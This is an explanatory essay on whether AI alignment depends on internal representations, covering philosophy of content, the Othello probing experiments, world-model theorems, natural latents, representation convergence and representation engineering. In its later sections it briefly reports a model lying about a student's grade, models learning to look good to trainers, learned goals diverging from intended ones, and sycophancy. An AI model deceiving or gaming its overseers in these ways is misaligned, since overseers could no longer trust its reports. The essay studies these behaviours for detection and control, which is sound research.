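# Does AI alignment depend on internal representations? Natural abstractions, representation engineering and model goals

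## What is an internal representation, and could a capable system do without one?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most current systems are neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple numerical units. They learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. Much alignment research assumes that a model's concepts, and perhaps its goals, are represented in these numbers, where researchers can find them, compare them with human ones and alter them.

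Three research programmes depend on some version of this assumption. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, an AI's concepts will largely match ours because the world favours certain ways of summarising it. Representation engineering, a set of methods that Andy Zou and colleagues brought together, assumes that researchers can read and change concepts inside a model. The theory of learned goals in "Risks from Learned Optimization" holds that a trained model may contain its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

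Some philosophers and roboticists, known as anti-representationalists, reject what the three have in common. They explain intelligent behaviour, or meaning, without treating inner states that stand for things as basic. If they are right, alignment researchers may be searching for states that do not exist, or finding states that have no definite meaning. How serious this threat is depends a good deal on how "representation" is defined.

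### Two senses of the word

For an engineer, a representation is any internal encoding of data that a model can use in a computation. Every layer of every neural network uncontroversially has representations in this sense. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for an inner state that is about something (its content), guides behaviour because of that content, and can be wrong. A puddle carries information about last night's rain but does not represent it in this narrower sense, because it cannot be wrong about the rain in the way a street map of Toronto can be wrong about Toronto.

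Explaining where content comes from is hard, because the obvious proposal, that a state means whatever causes it, cannot account for mistakes. Suppose some state in a brain or a network switches on whenever a dog comes into view, but also when a horse appears in bad light. We would like to say that the system has mistaken the horse for a dog. Under this proposal, though, the state means "dog or badly lit horse", so there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The proposal also doesn't explain why the state means "dog" rather than the pattern of light reaching the eye, which causes the state at least as reliably as the dog does.

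Ruth Millikan's influential theory ties a state's content to its function. A state means "dog" because its function is to respond to dogs. Ancestors that had the state did well by treating what was in front of them as a dog, and this is why their descendants have it. On this account, the parts of the system that use the state matter as much as whatever triggers it. Donald Davidson's thought experiment raises a problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate has no ancestors and no history, so the theory seems to imply that its states mean nothing. Nicholas Shea replies that the states have no settled content at first, but acquire it as the creature learns from feedback and its successful habits stabilise. Neural networks have no evolutionary past either, so a theory of content that covers them needs something like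 Shea's amendment.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim in machine learning. Its proponents observed that as models grow, they agree more about which inputs are similar, even when they have different designs and learned from different kinds of data. They proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that this agreement is a correlation, and correlation does not determine what a model represents. Two models could agree perfectly about which pictures are alike while both confuse dark horses with dogs. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved that accidental correlations increase as models get larger. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared, though some more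 local similarities remained.

### Three tests and a board game

Better evidence could come from the tests Harding develops for a network's activations in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The tests are based on three conditions that most philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about a property of the input. To check, a researcher trains a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the property from the activations alone.
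- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task. If a researcher removes the information and leaves the rest of the activation as it was, performance should get worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong, in which case the later layers treat the input as if it had a property that it lacks.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory and not as a definition.

The standard illustration is still a 2022 experiment with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games to predict a legal next move. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6. The researchers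 did not give it the rules or show it a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves (a quarter of all possible play), still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

They did not run Harding's exact tests, but their experiments examined much of the same evidence. To check whether the activations carried information about the board, they used a two-layer probe to read the contents of each square. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong more than a quarter of the time. To check whether the model used this information, they altered the activations until the probe reported one disc differently, then let the model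 continue. Its predictions shifted to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

The edits also produce a rather artificial case of misrepresentation. The list of moves implies a white disc on some square, but the edited activations encode a black one, and the model predicts moves as if the disc were black. Harding is mainly interested in the errors that systems make without intervention, and the experiment provides less evidence about those.

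Simple linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, had failed to recover the board, with error rates that never fell below 20%. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this left open the possibility that the more powerful probe, not the model, had computed the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely resolved this doubt by showing that a linear probe succeeds if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, simple linear edits to the activations also change the predicted moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since compared the probes with a stricter baseline, which includes who played on each square and how long ago but ignores every flip. The case for an internal board is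 again strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

That detail about labels bears on Fodor's problem. Li's team looked for "black", but the states turned out to track "mine". Downstream use explains why, because the legal moves depend on whose discs are whose, and the colours matter only for telling that. So use can rule out some candidate contents, but it may not rule out all of them. The model has only received lists of moves, so "the disc on E6 is mine" and "this list of moves has a certain complicated property" fit its states equally well. Harding avoids the question by defining representation relative to a task.

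The term "world model" can imply too much. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits reveal a board representation with a real role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model does not show that the system understands anything. World models can also have gaps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-trained networks against opponents designed to induce illegal moves, and for most of the networks at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

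### Four ways to do without representations

Anti-representationalists disagree about what exactly to reject, so evidence against one of them can leave another untouched.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most practical case for doing without internal representations. In his robots, signals from the surroundings drove behaviour directly, without a central model of the world. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again has little need to remember. His claim that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model of the world is about engineering, and experiments and theorems can count against it.

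Enactivists go further. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who founded the school in the same year with *The Embodied Mind*, held that cognition is something a living organism does as it keeps itself alive and engages with its surroundings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains, the original version denies that minds gather information from a ready-made world, represent it and compute over it. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their version radical enactivism, make a narrower claim. They allow that an organism's inner states vary reliably and usefully with things outside it, but deny that this covariation amounts to content, because nothing about it is true or false. On their view, basic minds have no content, and thought acquires it only with language and shared social practices.

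Daniel Dennett's interpretationism is a view about belief and desire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises his "intentional stance" as the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, because for some systems this gives the best predictions and explanations. Dennett accepts that a system can have inner mechanisms, but he denies that having a belief requires a further inner fact, such as a sentence in the head, beyond the pattern that makes the strategy work. Goal reductionism, the view that talk of a system's goals only summarises patterns in its behaviour, is closely related.

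Robert Brandom holds that meaning is social. To assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and to claim an entitlement to it, while everyone in the conversation keeps score of these commitments and entitlements. Brandom's inferentialism denies that inner states get their content by standing for things independently of this practice of giving and asking for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies the idea to language models and concludes that their outputs enter human scorekeeping but the models themselves keep no score. Fenoglio holds that no test of a model's abilities could change this conclusion, because it concerns the model's standing among people. By the same reasoning, no probe of the model's internal states could change it either.

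### Two replies to Brooks

Brooks's robots dealt with walls and obstacles they could sense. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out that much of thought is about things we cannot currently sense. As Facchin reconstructs their argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, some problems are "representation-hungry" because their subject is either absent, like tomorrow morning's coffee, or abstract, like the set of objects that belong to the pope. The pope's ring and robes look nothing alike, so no single signal identifies both as his. Macaques avoid fights with rivals they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, long after the grooming has stopped. It seems that something inside the animal must stand in for what it can no longer sense. Clark and Toribio argued that a general rejection of representations was premature because nobody had yet explained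 such behaviour without them, though they did not claim to have proved that it requires them.

Facchin, an anti-representationalist, tries to defuse the challenge without answering it. He argues that the challenge rests on the false assumption that the environment generally lacks the information needed for such tasks. Even if that assumption were true, he adds, representationalists hold other assumptions that commit them to conceding that their opponents have already met the challenge.

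The Othello model suggests a limit to the first argument. Its input contains the full list of moves, which is all the information it needs. Yet the model still forms an internal stand-in for the board, which is abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense because very different lists of moves can lead to the same position. So even when a system has information available in its input, we can't conclude that it doesn't also represent that information internally.

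The other reply is a mathematical proof. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent could achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, in which the chance of moving from one state to the next depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent sees the full state, chooses its actions without randomness and accepts goals as instructions. It must also be competent enough that, for every goal with up to *n* successive steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

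They prove that one can recover such an estimate from the agent's choices alone. Imagine a robot facing a door that opens on 70% of pushes. Offer it a pair of bets on its next 100 pushes. By pressing a left button first, it commits itself to the door opening at most *k* times; by pressing a right button, to more than *k* times. A competent robot picks the likelier bet. Repeat the offer for each *k*, and the choice will switch from right to left at around 70, which gives away the probability. The error of the estimate obeys

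$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the formal version, a goal with 100 pushes takes 201 steps. The error is then at most about 0.046 for a perfect agent and at most about 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. Longer goals require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that care only about the next state are an exception, because such an agent can be perfect at its task without anyone being able to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their environment.

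The theorem undermines the hope of reaching general competence without learning how the world works, but it is much less of a problem for Hutto and Myin. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's internal structure, so it would hold even for a table that listed the right action for every situation and goal. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it. In Harding's terms, the theorem establishes information but not use. A radical enactivist can accept all of this and say that an observer can extract information about the environment from the agent, just as one can read a tree's age from its rings, without either the agent or the tree representing anything.

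### The case for representations in language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, addresses what the theorem leaves open. The rival explanation is that language models work like the giant table, only retrieving and recombining memorised patterns. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up when circumstances vary; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

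Harding's misrepresentation test is deliberately left off the list because Yetman argues that success depends too loosely on accuracy for errors of representation to explain failure by themselves. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will still serve a driver who stays on them.

Yetman argues against the look-up table by citing the Othello model's success with openings it had never seen and a study of colour by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The model scored 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new, wrong name but kept the relations between colours the same. It can hardly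 have memorised those pairings, since they were unlikely to appear in its training data.

Behaviour alone never settles whether a system uses internal representations. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, or may just have taken every right turn. The decisive evidence has to come from inside the system. For Yetman, the linear probes and edits on the Othello model provide it, because they show both that the information is present and that it plays a causal role. Yetman claims only that some networks of this type use representations some of the time, and this evidence makes a strong case for that.

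Yetman leaves open what determines the content of those states. One of the paper's own examples shows why this matters in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when the researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had probably picked up some other feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences. Yetman replies that a state which tracks truth only through something else still carries information about truth. That is correct, but a state that responds to both dogs and badly lit horses also carries information about dogs, and this doesn't settle whether it represents dogs.

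## Will AI systems form the same concepts as humans?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect AI systems to learn concepts that humans would recognise, although a network could represent a great deal internally without doing so. The hypothesis combines three claims. Abstractability is the claim that most systems can be summarised briefly, because the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as "tree" or "car". Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, uses "natural" in this last sense.

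Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse could never predict what difference the movement of each of the cat's hairs makes, because noise drowns out such small effects. The cat's position and direction do matter, and would matter just as much to a bird or a robot. Wentworth adds in a set of lecture slides that something like abstractability must hold fairly often, or science could not work as it does.

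Abstractability is a claim about the world that could be true even if nothing had a mind, so someone who denies that minds contain representations can still accept it. Human-compatibility and convergence are claims about what minds do, so the dispute over representations is directly relevant to them.

### What alignment would gain

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks what it would take for a model that has only learned to predict its data to "know" human values. A simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain all the information about the trees, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents "tree". In trained neural networks, however, researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of them, that respond to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a network lacks the capacity to pass a description of every molecule from one stage of its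 computation to the next, so it has to rely on compact summaries. If human values have a similarly compact encoding, developers would need to find it and get the system to pursue it, rather than specify the values from scratch.

Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would learn a simple encoding of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would make a system pursue those values, because feedback is an imperfect proxy for what people want and a system could learn to look good to its trainers instead. He therefore put the chance of both steps succeeding at about 10%.

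Wentworth later explained that the 70% covered both the hypothesis and the claim that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, and raised the figure to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. People can share the concepts of liberty and equality and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. An AI might likewise have both concepts but no compact representation of how people weigh them.

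Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, expects an AI's concepts to be alien to us. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to this point. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's internal terms, developers could not reliably instil even the goal "do what I mean", and interpretability research would find only rough correlations. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that case, but gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

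Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than this summary suggests. It allowed that an AI might well have distinct thoughts about electrons. Yudkowsky expects more divergence in concepts connected with action, and the most in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own make-up. For instance, what is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it. Yudkowsky considers human values reflective in this sense. Another participant answered that human psychology is part of the AI's environment, so a system that has to predict people efficiently will need to model what they want. This is a good argument that an AI would know our values, but the same participant saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble them.

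Yudkowsky also guessed that their larger disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably make a system pursue any intended target, even one for which it has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he did not trust training alone to do it either.

### A theorem about translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that two theories can make exactly the same predictions even if their internal structures are completely different. An AI could therefore predict the world as well as we do using concepts that have nothing to do with ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that translation between its concepts and ours is still possible under a certain condition.

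Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. A latent variable is a quantity that helps explain a model's observations but is not observed directly. Could someone who knew the value of Bob's variable always work out Alice's?

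A gas that has settled to an even temperature shows when this is possible. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two small, well-separated regions of the gas, and let Alice's variable be the temperature. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the temperature, the state of one region gives no further information about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
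- **Redundancy.** Either region is enough to work out the temperature, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's.

When the conditions hold exactly, redundancy means we can compute Alice's variable from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and always get the same answer. Mediation means $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know Bob's variable, so the two answers are independent too. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither can vary, so Alice's variable has just one possible value once we know Bob's. An alien physicist might have no word for temperature, but if the alien's theory accounts for everything the two regions have in common, we could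 compute the temperature from it.

No other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as a latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Only a variable recoverable from each observation alone is translatable in both cases.

Real examples meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy by $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once we know Bob's is

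$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent once we know the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Redundancy holds only approximately, because if the coin is nearly fair, the two batches may have different majorities. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

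A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in serious doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. About 6% of possible biases fall in that range, and for them the uncertainty is about one bit. The theorem then gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So anyone who knows the coin's bias can name the majority side with very little uncertainty.

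The translation does not work in reverse. Knowing that heads came up more often doesn't tell us whether the chance of heads is 0.6 or 0.9, so the majority satisfies redundancy but not mediation. Translation in both directions requires two natural latents over the same observations. The bias is nearly a natural latent, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

### What the theorem leaves open

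Some observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that can be determined from each of them alone. The heights of a parent and child are related through shared genes, but those genes can't be determined from either height alone. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and give the examples of gases, dice and systems in which one property persists while everything else gets scrambled. They do not calculate the approximation errors for concepts such as "tree" or "fairness", and the theorem does not imply that human values are natural latents.

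The theorem also does not imply that Bob has Alice's concept. If Bob's latent variable is $X_1$, Bob has memorised the state of one region of gas and may never have thought about temperature. The temperature still counts as translatable because someone else could compute it from what Bob has stored, though the computation could be hopelessly complicated. In Harding's terms, Bob has information about the temperature but may not use it. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models also leaves open whether the information is used.

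Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that AI systems should tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the observations have in common, which favors its use in a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that any single observation reveals, which makes it useful to a system with missing inputs. This argument makes it plausible that AI systems and humans would converge on the same concepts, but whether training produces that convergence is an empirical question.

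Critics had raised related problems in 2023. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theory did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions, that its theorems applied only to infinitely large systems, and that its definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. They also found the lack of major experiments worrying, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more bluntly called the technical ideas oversold.

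Wentworth conceded the points about encoding and infinite systems, but replied that the physical world supplies a preferred division into variables because causes act locally. Wentworth had run a few simple experiments on small image networks, but thought it too early for decisive tests while the theory was still changing. The 2025 theorem largely meets the objection about infinite systems, since its error bounds apply to two finite observations. It assumes that the agents agree on how to divide up the world and does not explain why they would. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still described the question of how networks encode natural abstractions as wide open.

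### Do neural networks converge in practice?

Much of the evidence comes from comparing networks with one another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, relies partly on comparisons between vision and language models. Researchers give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether the two models treat the same items as similar.

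*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why these scores would rise as models grow, even if the models weren't converging. One is width, the number of values in each activation. A common measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' patterns of similarity across all the items at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the activations are wide and there are few items, even unrelated random data score well above 0. The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score is more likely to be high by chance.

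To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that the captions no longer match their photographs, then repeat the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains is accidental. They do this a few hundred times to learn how high a score chance can produce. They then set to zero any real score that is not higher than 95% of the accidental ones, and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

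They applied this to 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of models. The upward trend in CKA disappeared, and the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A more local measure finds the ten items most similar to each item in each model, its neighbours, and counts how many the two models share. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired models became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

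This still gives Wentworth's hypothesis some support, because sorting things into kinds depends more on which things resemble each other than on exact distances. But two models can agree about which things are neighbours and still draw the line between dogs and wolves in different places, and Fodor's disjunction problem applies to both. The models also learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so they may be converging on human habits as much as on the structure of the world.

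That last worry does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite its discovery of human chess concepts as evidence for natural abstractions. They also cite evidence against strong versions of convergence. In one experiment, networks with the same design learned different representations of simple algebraic tasks, even when trained on the same data in the same order.

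In May 2026, Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the reported convergence comes from shared architecture, and that training makes models' representations less similar.

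They did not apply the shuffling correction. Activations in models of this size are typically thousands of values wide, so with only 800 problems, accidental similarity probably inflates both scores. It is less likely to explain the difference between them, since training does not change a model's width. The untrained models also scored higher on a nearest-neighbour measure, which width barely affects, with 0.592 against 0.435 for the trained models. With five neighbours per problem, chance alone would produce a score below 0.01.

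The difference is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that training destroys shared concepts. All the models received the same text, and untrained networks may preserve superficial resemblances in it, such as length or wording. Photographs and captions have few superficial features in common, so the agreement Gröger and colleagues found is better evidence of shared concepts.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. Similarity was high in the layers before a probe could detect correctness (0.875) and much lower afterwards (0.274). This drop fits Yudkowsky's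 expectation that concepts diverge as they get closer to action. But the late layers also prepare each model's output in its own vocabulary, which may explain some of the drop.

### Does relevance depend on the body?

Enactivists have a more basic reason to doubt that an AI would share our concepts. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the living cell, which has to keep some substances in and expel others to stay alive. What counts as food or waste depends on the kind of organism. Enactivists extend this to all perception and hold that the world a creature perceives consists of what matters to its survival.

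Cannon builds two arguments on this idea. The first is that an entity's values depend on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. The second is that if similar beings have similar values, the way to align an AI is to make it as much like us as possible, with a body, a place in a social and physical environment, tools that extend its reach, and a precarious existence to maintain. Cannon concedes that similarity does not guarantee alignment, since humans are very alike and still threaten one another with nuclear weapons. An AI made more like us might also lose the advantages of being a machine.

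Creatures with different natures may form the same concepts, just as birds and bats both evolved wings. So even if a creature's concepts depend on its nature, the argument does not show that AI systems and humans will form different ones.

The objection has more force against the starting point of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which concerns agents who already predict the same observations and divide them up in the same way. On Cannon's view, a creature's body and needs determine what it notices. The theorem doesn't imply that a creature with no interest in gases will ever form a concept of temperature. Wentworth accepts a version of this point, saying that people who have never encountered snow may have no concept of it but will immediately recognise it as a distinct thing when they do. Once two agents make the same predictions about the same gas, the proof applies whatever their bodies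 are like.

Language models are an unusual case for Cannon's argument because they have no bodies to maintain, but learn to predict text in which people wrote about what mattered to them. Human interests have already shaped what the models learn about, so training should favour human concepts, including concepts of what we value. Cannon's argument best supports the claim that knowing what matters to humans does not make it matter to the model.

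## Can researchers read and change concepts inside a model?

A model may represent what matters to people, but that is little use to developers who can't find the representation. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes a general method for finding concepts inside language models and changing them. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, so that shifting the activations along that direction strengthens the concept and shifting them the opposite way weakens it.

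To find a direction for honesty, researchers run a true statement through the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They subtract one run's activations from the other's and repeat this with more statements. Each statement's topic is the same in both runs, so it should mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the instructions changed. The researchers then look for the direction that the differences have in common.

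Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. For one statement, its activation is (4, 6) after the honest instruction and (2, 2) after the dishonest one. For another statement, the activations are (5, 4) and (1, 0). The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average (3, 4). Dividing this average by its length, 5, gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Zou and colleagues usually use principal component analysis instead, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. If one first reverses the sign of every other difference, as they do, this method gives the same direction here.

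Researchers score an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in $v$ and adding the results. The two honest activations score 7.2 and 6.2, and the two dishonest ones score 2.8 and 0.6. A new activation, (1, 2), scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is in the dishonest range. Researchers can steer the model towards honesty by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation while the model runs. Adding $5v$, or (3, 4), turns (1, 2) into (4, 6), which scores 7.2. They can instead remove the direction from (1, 2) by subtracting $2.2v$, which leaves (−0.32, 0.24) and a score of 0. In both cases, later layers use the changed activation.

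Zou and colleagues call this approach top-down. Researchers who work bottom-up trace how individual neurons and their connections form circuits that carry out a task. Zou's team argue that bottom-up work takes a lot of manual effort and is unlikely ever to explain a whole network, since some networks still function after researchers remove entire layers. But a direction found top-down does not explain how the model computes the concept or what later layers do with it.

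### The original honesty experiments

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. They first tested a direction for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Across three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, choosing the answer with the highest probability under the model gave an average accuracy of 32.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score, measured using the direction, raised accuracy to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47.2%.

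Probes of a model's internal representations are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. Some researchers concluded that the models often knew the right answer and dishonestly gave another. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes often do better because their confidence is more accurate on questions where the model is unsure, rather than because they reveal more answers that the model confidently knows.

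The honesty direction distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to lie in over 90% of new examples. Zou's team also tested it when nobody had told the model to lie. In one scenario, the model played a student who had received a D−, had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report the grade. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the dishonesty score rose. The score also rose when the model was only discussing the consequences of lying.

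Steering the models by adding a direction built from instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Recomputing the difference between the instructions for every new input raised accuracy much more, to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation.

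They propose four kinds of test for a direction:

- **Correlation.** The score predicts the concept on new inputs. This shows that the activations carry the information, as in Harding's first test.
- **Manipulation.** Adding or subtracting the direction changes behaviour, so the direction has a causal effect.
- **Termination.** Performance drops when researchers remove the direction, so the model needed it.
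- **Recovery.** Researchers remove the concept completely and put back only the activity they identified. If performance returns, that activity is sufficient.

Their evidence about honesty comes from the first two kinds of test. They ran the termination test on utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, and found that different tests can give conflicting results. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, predicted utility best but barely changed what the model wrote. Another direction predicted utility well and steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

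### How well do such directions work now?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison with simpler methods. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

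Subtracting the average activation of the non-examples from that of the examples gave a direction that scored 0.942, slightly better than asking a language model to judge the text (0.929). Zou's procedure scored only 0.712, but it was at a slight disadvantage because Wu's team paired examples at random, while Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone.

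Steering went much worse. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency, and Wu's team combined the ratings so that a low rating on any one of them pulled the total down. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for the difference of averages and 0.127 for Zou's procedure. An ordinary linear probe was one of the worst steering methods (0.098), even though it was almost the best detector (0.940). The best direction, which Wu's team trained for detection and steering at the same time, scored 0.543.

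Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the difference of averages to character traits. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted and controlled the personality changes that further training on a narrow task can cause. Developers can subtract such a vector while the model runs. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector during further training so that the model is pushed less toward learning the trait, then removes it afterward.

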